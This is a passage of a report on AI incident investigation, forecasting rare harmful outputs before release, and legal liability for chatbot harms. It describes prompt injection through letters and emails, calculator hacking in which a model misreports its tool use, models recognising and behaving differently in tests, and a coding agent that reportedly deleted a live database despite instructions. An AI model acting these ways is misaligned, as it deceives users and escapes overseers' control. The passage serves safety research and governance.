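- Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. The term does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

In the case of the letter that gets the telephone company's assistant to change an address, a system factor might be training that did not teach the model to ignore instructions in documents. The contextual factors would include the letter and the assistant's power to change addresses. The cognitive error could be one of understanding, if the model mistook the letter's instruction for the customer's, or one of decision-making, if the model recognised where the instruction came from and followed it anyway.

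A developer would probably repair those two errors differently, but the conversation alone may not show an investigator which one occurred. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping the full inputs and outputs of every component, including the model's written reasoning. An investigator also needs the exact model version and settings, and a record of recent changes and what each tool did. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) adds to this list the agent's memory and the messages it sends to other agents. Even a full record may mislead, because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer.

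Ezell and colleagues apply their framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Public information shows that the email got past Copilot's filters and worked, but not whether the model treated the hidden instructions as the user's, or whether Microsoft's fix would stop a similar attack.

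Official reporting forms also treat causes differently (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). With the European Commission's form, a company first reports what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves the root cause to a final report. With the framework from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, the company states from the start whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor. The OECD's approach collects more detail, but the company has to answer when it may know least. A week after releasing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that each change "may have played a part". A form with tick boxes could have made that explanation look more certain than it was.

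### What outsiders cannot check

How much an investigator can establish depends on their access to the AI system. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical case in which a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and three parties investigate.

| Investigator | Main evidence | Finding | Confidence |
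|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model and its training data | Tampered training examples caused the behaviour | High |
| Financial firm | Prompts, documents and tool records | A suspicious document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself | Medium |
| Regulator | The assistant's outputs | The harm is systematic, but its cause is unclear | Low |

A regulator can't tell a fault in the model from a fault in its input, because both can produce the same output. The developer can, but it may have the most to lose from the answer. After Grok's antisemitic posts, US lawmakers had to write to xAI to ask how it tested its models before release (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025).

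Evidence also disappears, since the text a model received may be gone as soon as it has replied unless somebody logged it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a work on insurance, points out that a web page with hidden instructions may have changed by the time anyone investigates. Anthropic's default was to keep inputs and outputs for 30 days, according to Ezell and colleagues, and some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI can arrange for no storage. Claude Code's users started complaining in early March and Anthropic published its explanation in late April, so by then a 30-day log would no longer have included the earliest conversations.

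The developer may also have replaced the model in the meantime without telling anyone. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore want a verifiable, dated record that links each output to the model version and settings that produced it. Without one, an outsider who repeats a harmful conversation and gets a safe answer can't tell whether the developer fixed the fault, the first answer happened by chance, or the original report was wrong.

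Public incident databases can't fill this gap. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) acknowledges that outsiders seldom know the exact causes, and presents a way for experts to infer likely ones from public reports. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a newer catalogue, has 487 records involving AI agents. In its main sample, 54% of the records about fully autonomous systems involved real harm, compared with 8% of those about systems that need human approval.

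The registry does not establish that autonomy causes harm. Almost all its records about systems that need approval describe weaknesses that researchers disclosed or demonstrated, often before anyone was hurt, while many of those about autonomous systems describe real incidents. Kumar and colleagues warn against using the registry to estimate failure rates or causal effects, but it can show that a kind of failure exists. For example, it includes 92 failures that no attacker triggered, whereas all 1,054 cases in one well-known test of agents involve an attacker.

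### Is one layer fundamental?

Kumar and colleagues write that "agent failures are system failures", because a model does harm only in combination with things such as passwords, tools and untrusted text. In one case they record, a coding agent on Replit, a programming platform, reportedly deleted a company's live database in July 2025 after being told repeatedly not to change anything. The deletion would not have happened if the model had followed instructions or if the agent had lacked permission to delete the database.

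Musk's remark about the foundation model reflects the opposing view, that the model is the real problem and everything else is a patch. A good practical argument for this view is that a fault in a model affects every product that uses it, while a better system prompt protects only one. Someone could make a similar case for blaming the architecture, since nearly every chatbot processes instructions and documents as a single stream of tokens.

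But something that is always present cannot explain why a failure happened when it did. If xAI's account is right, the old instructions explain why Grok praised Hitler on 8 July and not the week before. The model's training may explain why a few lines about tone were enough to cause this. Both explanations can be correct because they address different questions, so a company that gives only one has explained only part of the failure.

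The published incidents fit the combined view better, but a company can use that view as an excuse. If it says everything contributed, it may never measure how much each part did. The *FIGS* results show that these contributions can be measured, at least for models and prompts. They also show why no general figure exists for the share of failures that comes from training, since the effect of changing the model depends on which models are compared. Changing the model alone cut sycophancy by 37 points in the move from Gemini 3.8 Flash to GPT-6 Astra, but would have cut it by only about 11 in a move from Gemini to GPT-5.6 Sol.

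## Can failures be forecast before release?

Before release, the telephone company might test its support assistant in 1,000 conversations and find no failures. The failure rate could still be about 0.3%, which would mean about 3,000 failures in the first million conversations with customers.

The 0.3% comes from the rule of three, a rule of thumb for samples without failures. If each conversation fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failures in n conversations is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is close to 3. If the rate were any higher, the company would have had a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The true rate may be far lower than 0.3%, or even zero, but 1,000 conversations are too few to show it.

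*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives an example in which one prompt in 100 million is likely to make a chatbot comply with a request it should refuse. A test with a million prompts would probably include none of these, but ten billion prompts from users would include about 100.

Developers can't run ten billion tests before each release. They can either extrapolate from a small test or make the test resemble real use closely enough that the failure rates are similar. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI have tried one approach each.

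### Extrapolating from near misses

A tester who sees two refusals can't tell which was the closer call. One query might have had a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer and the other a 1 in a billion chance. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore measured elicitation probabilities instead of counting failures. They convert each query's elicitation probability p into a score:

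score = −log(−log p)

The logarithms are natural. A higher p gives a higher score, and any score the forecast produces converts back to a probability between 0 and 1.

The forecast assumes that the riskiest queries follow a straight line:

log(share of queries with a higher score) = a × score + b

The assumption that the scores have a Gumbel tail comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. Jones and colleagues fit the line's parameters, a and b, to the ten highest scores in the test set, then extend the line to estimate the score that only one query in a million, for example, would exceed.

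A simplified example uses two points instead of ten. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 0.000001 and the worst of 1,000 has 0.0001. The score rises by about 0.41, so the forecast adds another 0.41 for each further tenfold increase in queries.

| Number of queries | Score of the worst query | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
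| 1,000 (measured) | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.41 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | −1.00 | 6.5% |

A developer who tested 1,000 queries would probably have seen only refusals, yet the worst query in a million is forecast to get a harmful answer about 7% of the time. This forecast is sensitive to small measurement errors. If the worst of the 1,000 queries had a 0.00005 probability of getting a harmful answer instead of 0.0001, the forecast for the worst in a million would fall to 2.6%. If the probability were 0.0002, the forecast would rise to 13.6%.

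Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three measures of risk:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. In the example, it is 6.5% for a million queries.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 1.7%, it is about 1 in 100,000 in the example.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer when users ask each of the n queries once, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

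Total risk can be high even when no single query looks dangerous, because small risks add up over many queries, as they do over repeated attempts.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude generate up to 100,000 queries on each of 19 topics involving dangerous chemicals or biological agents. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They mainly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and versions of both from before safety training, so the results describe models from 2024.

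The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, this rose to 86%. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasting too high is safer than forecasting too low, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more.

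Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without generating any replies. A real harmful answer could be worded in many ways. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers generated replies and checked them for a key term. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst query would have more than a 50% chance of producing that term.

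The method also worked without hostile queries. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet system prompts for ordinary jobs such as sales and medicine, then asked it multiple-choice questions that included a bad option, such as seeking more power. Their forecasts of the highest probability of choosing the bad option were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

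Later results are less encouraging. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to real users' prompts that were labeled toxic in the dataset. They scored each prompt by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The worst-case forecast was too low for all 11 open models they tested, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

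Forecast errors can come from chance and from the shape of the tail. Chance usually pushes the forecast up because of how the method estimates the rarity of its top ten queries, which may be why the 2025 forecasts were more often too high than too low. The forecast will be too low if risk climbs faster than the straight line among the rarest queries, or if the test set happens to lack a rare and dangerous kind of query. For instance, someone who tests only polite requests can't extrapolate from them to a jailbreak that one user in 10,000 will try.

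Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its risks follow the line. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version cut it by a factor of 3.2. Without a safety constraint, however, this training can make a model predictable by making it fail reliably. In an early attempt without one, the forecast became much more accurate, but the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%.

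The straight-line assumption may be more reasonable for some behaviours than for others. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) measured the toxicity of single replies from four small open models and found tails close to the Gumbel type. This gives the assumption some support, although the study did not measure elicitation probabilities. Zhou also found that small samples can be very misleading. With 2,000 prompts, disturbing a model's inputs seemed to change the shape of its tail substantially, but with 30,000 prompts the difference shrank by a factor of 30. A standard check of how well the curve fitted the data had not revealed the problem.

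Better measurements might help. Estimating an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 by simply repeating a query takes tens of thousands of replies. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced the number by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. They then corrected for the change by giving each harmful reply a weight:

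weight = (probability of the reply from the real model) / (probability of the reply from the unsafe version)

Importance sampling estimates how often a model will fail by collecting replies from an unsafe version of it. If the unsafe version is 100 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful reply, that reply counts as one hundredth of a failure. This method matched the results of brute-force repetition with a tenth to a twentieth as many replies. It requires access to the model's internal workings, so outsiders can't use it on ChatGPT.

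Angell and colleagues also report that their estimates for one set of queries accurately predicted the worst-case risk on another. This was a fairly easy test because they had written 25 versions of each of 309 harmful queries and divided them at random, so for nearly every query in the second set, the first contained another version of it. The second set was also little more than twice as large as the first, whereas a developer may need to extrapolate by a factor of thousands or millions.

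### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI's method avoids extrapolation by testing a new model on what users have recently written. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message.
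2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Have another model grade the replies for each known kind of misbehaviour, and use the resulting rates as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations and compare.

The study covered four releases, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 categories, including hateful content, help with violence, and lying about tool use. The sample left out business customers, users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models, and conversations with attached files. The same grader produces both the forecast and the outcome, so a match shows that the grader's count was predictable, even if the grader is sometimes wrong.

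OpenAI's usual alternative is a set of challenging prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared the two methods on the 13 occasions when the real rate of some type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 cases (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%). Thirteen cases are not many, but the simulation was right in every case the prompts got right, and in five more. Three of the prompts' six misses involved extremist content. The prompts had produced no failures of this type from any of the models, so they could not predict a change in either direction.

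Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This overstates how accurate the predictions were, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation, compared with about 0.87 for assuming that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2.

The study's main statistical test led to the same conclusion. Overall, the simulation did not forecast GPT-5.4's rates better than assuming no change. It did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but some of its errors were large. The table shows rates per 100,000 replies for six of the categories.

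| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools is impressive, since the rate had tripled and no one could have predicted that from GPT-5.2's record. But the simulation also predicted that the rate of made-up facts would halve, and it rose. The simulation beat the assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. A developer doesn't know beforehand which rates will change that much, so it can't use the simulation only where it works best.

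These GPT-5.4 forecasts were also partly made after release. OpenAI registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model came out, and a revised set on 20 April, after improving the simulation but before the researchers looked at the outcomes. The March forecasts did not beat the assumption of no change either, and their small advantage over the challenging prompts could be due to chance. The method is promising, but OpenAI has yet to show that a forecast made before release reliably beats the previous month's figures.

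### Why calculator hacking fooled the simulation

Calculator hacking is a small deception that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model uses its web browsing tool to do a calculation but behaves as though it had searched for information. A user who asks for the total cost of a phone contract might therefore believe the model looked something up when it only multiplied two numbers. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) classifies this as reward hacking.

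For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with GPT-5.4's own conversations from after its release. Any difference between the two runs had to come from the conversations, because nothing else had changed. Any remaining difference from the model's real behaviour had to come from the artificial environment, meaning the software and tools around the model.

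Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must have accounted for a factor of at least eight in calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was generating the replies with different software from the live product, which OpenAI has since corrected. This is fairly good news for the method, because engineers can improve software more easily than they can predict what users will write.

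Agents are harder to simulate because a single task can involve hundreds of actions on files and websites that keep changing. Since an unreleased agent could damage live systems, OpenAI has another model imitate the tools' responses. A judge model was given pairs of real and simulated records and had to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had only the basic set-up. When that model could also consult the original session, a copy of the code and records of past tool responses, the judge chose wrongly 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. The comparison covered only the last turn of each session, so it doesn't show that OpenAI could convincingly simulate an agent's work over several days.

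### Changed users and determined attackers

A forecast applies to a model on a particular mix of prompts. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often 12 models would produce extremely long replies, and also tested ten of them for endless repetition. Their estimates changed substantially when they generated the prompts differently, and they warn against reading them as rates in real use.

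Usage changes for many reasons, such as a new feature, an election or the start of the school year. Across OpenAI's categories, the typical variation in misbehaviour during one model's life was larger than the typical change from one model to the next. Some of the variation within a model's life came from OpenAI's own adjustments, including new system prompts. Whatever the cause, a forecast that is accurate at release can be wrong a month later. Williams and colleagues think basing forecasts on only the most recent conversations would help.

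A test with much older conversations suggests how quickly the data go out of date. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) ran OpenAI's models on about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. For three recent models, Williams and colleagues report an average error of a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. This is surprisingly good, and it means outsiders can make rough forecasts without private conversations. But for the six categories most closely related to agents' work, which people rarely gave chatbots in 2023, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large as for the others.

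Attackers cause a different problem because they respond to what the model does. The simulation keeps the user's messages fixed and generates only one new reply, so a simulated attacker cannot try again after a refusal. Jones and colleagues also assumed that attackers do not adapt. This matters because most of the published defences that Nasr and colleagues re-examined failed once the researchers adapted their attacks.

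Persistence is easier to forecast than ingenuity. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use a small number of attempts to estimate how the success probability p varies between requests, then calculate the share of requests that would succeed at least once in N attempts:

share = 1 − average of (1 − p)^N

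Some models that looked robust in ordinary tests became much less safe as N grew. The formula estimates what an attacker gains by repeating the same kind of attempt, but an attacker who learns from each refusal could do better than it predicts.

### Models that recognise tests

A forecast can also fail because a model behaves differently when it detects a test. Many tests are easy to detect. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or real use. For every kind of traditional test, the model classed at least 98.9% of the records as tests, while it classed only 5.4% of real conversations as tests. It often seemed to rely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

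Newer models are better at telling tests from real conversations. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a mixture of test records and real conversations, and measured how often each model would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would give 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model from each of the three closed-source developers did better than its predecessors.

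A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted or act on it. In tests of alignment (whether a model does what its developer intends), GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, depending on the kind of test. In real conversations the figure was 0.018%. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) notes that training against deception reduced covert misbehaviour in OpenAI's models but also made them more aware of their situation. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the test. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model because the model so often mentioned being tested.

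It is less clear how much this distorts results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most a small effect on open models' answers. Another study it cites suggests that knowledge of tests can make a model behave more safely even if the model never mentions it. Testing can also make models behave less safely. All six models that Hsu and Arnesen compared behaved worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in similar real use, and a model might take more risks if it concludes that nothing in a simulation is real.

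A test can sometimes help predict how an AI agent will behave after release even if the agent suspects it is being tested. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), which concerns tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the surroundings. An agent that finds a request to shut down a power station implausible in a test would probably find it implausible in real use too, so the test would still be informative. But if a fake-looking file name makes the agent suspicious, the test may reveal little about how it behaves with real files.

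OpenAI's simulation is hard to tell from real use because it uses real conversations. GPT-5.2 classed 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real ones. However, in this check GPT-5.2 continued conversations it had written itself. In an actual forecast, a new model continues an older model's conversations, and the change of model might be noticeable. Li and colleagues found that even after another model had rewritten up to nine messages at the end of a conversation, the original model's style still affected whether it looked like a test.

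### The case, the rate or the kind?

No one can yet predict individual failures. Johnson and Huo's tipping formula is meant to do this, but so far the only evidence for it is weak and comes from small models. Angell and colleagues come closer in practice, because they can estimate the chance of a harmful answer to a particular query. That chance is often small but not zero. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked the most likely token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful queries. When it sampled tokens at random and answered each query 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

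Even with an exact probability, a developer can't tell which of the 10,000 answers will be harmful, and the probability applies only to the exact wording of the query. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each query 25 times without trying to get past the guardrails. For one query, the chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the riskiest rewording, so a developer who tested only the original would have judged it safe.

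Rates are more predictable, at least for misbehaviour that is fairly common and already has a name. OpenAI puts the simulation's median error at a factor of 1.5, but doesn't expect it to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Tail forecasting is meant for rarer failures, but its errors are much larger. Williams and colleagues suggest extending the simulation by oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling, as importance sampling does. That would still miss a failure that depends on a new feature, because no old conversation would trigger it.

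New kinds of failure are the hardest to forecast. OpenAI's search of simulated replies would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but the researchers established this only afterwards. Calculator hacking is also only one example, and it was relatively common. After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers searched about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kind of misalignment. They calculated that the search should have found any that occurred at a rate of about 1 in 35,000 conversations or higher.

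By the rule of three, 700,000 conversations should be enough to rule out any misbehaviour more common than about 1 in 230,000. The search's threshold is higher because Williams and colleagues assumed that the search might need ten examples to identify a new kind of misbehaviour, and allowed for up to ten new kinds. They also assumed that the search never misses a kind with ten examples, but one past success isn't enough to show that. On the same assumptions, a search of 200,000 simulated conversations before release could miss anything rarer than 1 in 10,000. A chatbot that gives 10 million replies a day could then produce up to 1,000 cases of an unknown misbehaviour daily.

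Some new kinds of failure will appear only in use. For example, OpenAI's long-running model found ways around obstacles that the company's existing tests had not revealed. OpenAI reports that when it improved the model's results on tests built from those incidents, the model also behaved more safely in actual use.

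## Who is responsible when an unpredicted failure does harm?

OpenAI can estimate how many replies in 100,000 will contain a given kind of misbehaviour, but it can't tell which ones. If one of those replies hurts somebody, the company could truthfully argue that nobody had foreseen it. Whether a court would accept that defence depends on exactly what was unforeseen.

### Careless companies and defective products

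People who suffer harm usually sue for negligence or product liability. In a negligence claim, they have to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person or company would have, and caused harm as a result. In a product liability claim, they have to show that a defect in the product caused the harm. They don't have to prove carelessness, which is why lawyers call this strict liability. The two claims are more alike when the complaint is about a product's design, because many American courts then ask whether the maker could have used a safer design at a reasonable cost.

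Foreseeability limits both negligence and product liability claims. A careless defendant normally pays only for the kinds of harm a reasonable person would have foreseen. A manufacturer has to make its product safe for the ways it should expect people to use it, which can include misuse.

Courts generally don't require a defendant to have foreseen the exact event. The standard British example is *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, which the House of Lords decided in 1963. Post Office workers left an open manhole unattended, with a tent over it and paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The boy won because anybody could have foreseen that a child might burn himself on a lamp, even though the explosion was a freak event.

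A year later, the Court of Appeal took a narrower view in *Doughty v Turner*. A lid slipped into a vat of molten chemicals at a factory, and a minute or two later a reaction nobody knew about threw the hot liquid over a worker. The factory should have foreseen a splash, but the court treated the eruption as a different kind of accident, and the worker lost. Lawyers still argue about whether the two decisions are consistent. The outcome evidently depends a lot on how broadly a court describes the harm, and this will be just as true in cases about AI systems.

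### Which sense of "unpredictable"?

Suppose a bank runs a support agent on a model it rents from an AI developer, and the agent shows a customer somebody else's account details once in every 200,000 conversations. If the agent handles two million conversations a year, the bank should expect about ten leaks a year, even though it can't predict which conversations will leak. If the leaks occur independently, the chance of a year without any is about 1 in 22,000. A bank that knows this rate can't plausibly call the next leak unforeseeable.

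But a foreseeable harm isn't always the result of carelessness. Car makers know that people will die in their cars, and courts don't hold them liable for every death. The American judge Learned Hand put the extra step into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. If each leak costs customers $5,000 on average, ten leaks cost $50,000 a year. Suppose the bank could prevent nine of the ten by limiting what the agent can look up, at a cost of $20,000 a year. That would save $45,000, so failing to do it is careless. A further filter that costs another $20,000 and stops half of the remaining leaks would save only $2,500, and by this test the bank can do without it.

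Few courts do this calculation, and the formula helps little when the loss is a life. But it does separate foreseeability from carelessness, which the argument about unpredictability tends to confuse. A known failure rate makes the harm foreseeable, but whether the company was careless depends on what it could reasonably have done about that rate.

The defence is stronger when the kind of failure is new. Before GPT-5.1, for example, no one had reported calculator hacking. Someone who lost money because of the first such reply would have trouble showing that OpenAI should have foreseen it, unless a court described the harm as broadly as "misleading a user about where an answer came from". The defence weakens with time, because after one company publicly reports an incident, its competitors can hardly claim that they had no warning.

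### A bank's agent leaks an account

The bank's case can also help identify who should have acted. A customer attaches a letter and asks the agent for help with it, and the agent replies with another customer's statements. The cause could be the permissions, the training or the architecture.

| What went wrong | Who could best have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The bank let the agent open every customer's records, although it needed only those of the person signed in | The bank |
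| An update made the model much worse at keeping data confidential, and the developer didn't detect this or didn't tell its customers | The developer, and also the bank if it put the update into use without testing it |
| The letter contained hidden instructions, and the model followed them | Whoever decided that a model reading strangers' letters should also have access to other people's records |

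If the permissions caused the failure, the developer has a good defence, since it had no say in what the bank connected to the model. If the training caused it, the bank can't inspect or repair the model, though it could have compared the old and new versions before switching.

Responsibility is hardest to assign for the harm caused by the hidden instructions. No developer knows how to make a model reliably ignore them, so it seems unfair to blame the developer for failing to. But the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has published a warning that no product can fully remove this risk, and anyone who builds a bank's agent should have read it. Using the model for this task was therefore the avoidable mistake. That decision is usually the bank's, but it becomes partly the developer's if they sold the model as suitable for handling bank accounts or helped to build the agent.

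To the customer, the bank is responsible in all three versions. Under the EU's data protection law, a bank that decides how to use its customers' data must keep it secure, whoever supplies the software, and normally has 72 hours to report a breach to the regulator. EU rules on banks' computer systems also leave a bank fully responsible when it buys a service from another company. The bank can then try to recover its costs from the developer, but the amount may depend more on their contract than on who was at fault.

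Customers may also struggle to prove causation. Courts usually require proof that proper care would more likely than not have prevented the harm. Suppose the developer skipped a repair that would have stopped 40% of the leaks. It is responsible for about four of the ten leaks a year, but each customer has only a 40% chance of being one of those four, so all ten could lose. If the repair would have stopped 60%, all ten could win. Courts have made exceptions in a few areas, such as some asbestos cases, but there is no settled rule for AI systems.

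### What courts have decided so far

The best-known final decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. A chatbot on the airline's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a ticket and apply for a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow this. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told him. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

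The decision matters because the tribunal held the deployer responsible without asking how the chatbot had come to make the mistake or whether anyone could have predicted it. However, it doesn't bind any other court, and the wrong answer was a factual error rather than a guardrail failure. A California statute has barred a similar defense since January 2026. A company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the system caused the harm autonomously, though it can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that something else caused it.

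The court in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* examined the law in more depth, but the case never reached trial. Sewell Setzer, aged 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, a companion app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, and in May 2025 the judge mostly refused. At that stage, a judge must assume that the claimant's allegations are true. The *Order* (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025) therefore addresses how the law would apply if Garcia could prove her account.

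On negligence, the court relied on a Florida precedent under which a defendant has a duty when its activity creates a foreseeable "zone of risk" to others and it is in a position to control that risk. This test does not require a company to predict a particular conversation. Garcia alleged that the defendants knew of the dangers before release, and the court held that this was enough to establish a duty to reduce the risk or take precautions.

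The court let Garcia bring product liability claims over the design of the app, such as the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms, but not over the ideas the characters expressed. Courts don't usually treat ideas or words as products. The title of *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, an article by the law firm Morrison Foerster, is broader than this ruling supports.

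Guardrail failures can be hard to classify as either design or expression. A missing age check is clearly a design matter. A company also designs its safety training, but when that training fails, the harm comes through words. A court could therefore treat weak safety training as a design defect, or treat the chatbot's reply as expression and dismiss the claim. The judge did not have to decide this, and also declined to rule at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

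The order also matters to developers that only supply a model. Under Florida law, a component's maker is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in integrating it into a product and the integration made the product defective. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed its own technology and essential computing services, and the court let that claim continue. It added that Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used similar technology that Google had made public. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that publishes a method would be safer from such claims than one whose engineers help a bank set up its agent.

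JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 and that the court dismissed the case. No court decided whether the app had caused Setzer's death. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, thought such early victories would attract more lawsuits but might give claimants false hope about the outcome.

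### Raine and the cases that followed

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16 in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him. According to TechSpot, they accuse OpenAI of distributing a defective product and of "failing to warn parents about known dangers". OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and attributes the harm at least partly to misuse and "unforeseeable use". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) also reports the company's arguments that the chatbot told Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown serious signs of risk for years before using it.

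The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", as quoted in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The family seems to have the better argument on foreseeability, because many teenagers use ChatGPT and some of them will be suicidal. In the month the Raines sued, OpenAI itself wrote that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. But this was about four months after Adam's death, so it doesn't prove what the company knew while he was using the chatbot.

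The 100 referrals to help show that the guardrails often worked, but they don't settle the matter either way, since a guardrail that has worked 100 times can still fail the next time. The family may find causation harder to prove, because they would have to show that safer replies would probably have changed what happened.

Litigation against OpenAI is ongoing. In February 2026, a judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful death lawsuits against the company in California's state courts (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). A related federal case, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself. In April, the federal judge refused to pause it while the state case over the mother's death continued (Daily Journal, 2026). That ruling was procedural and did not decide who was at fault.

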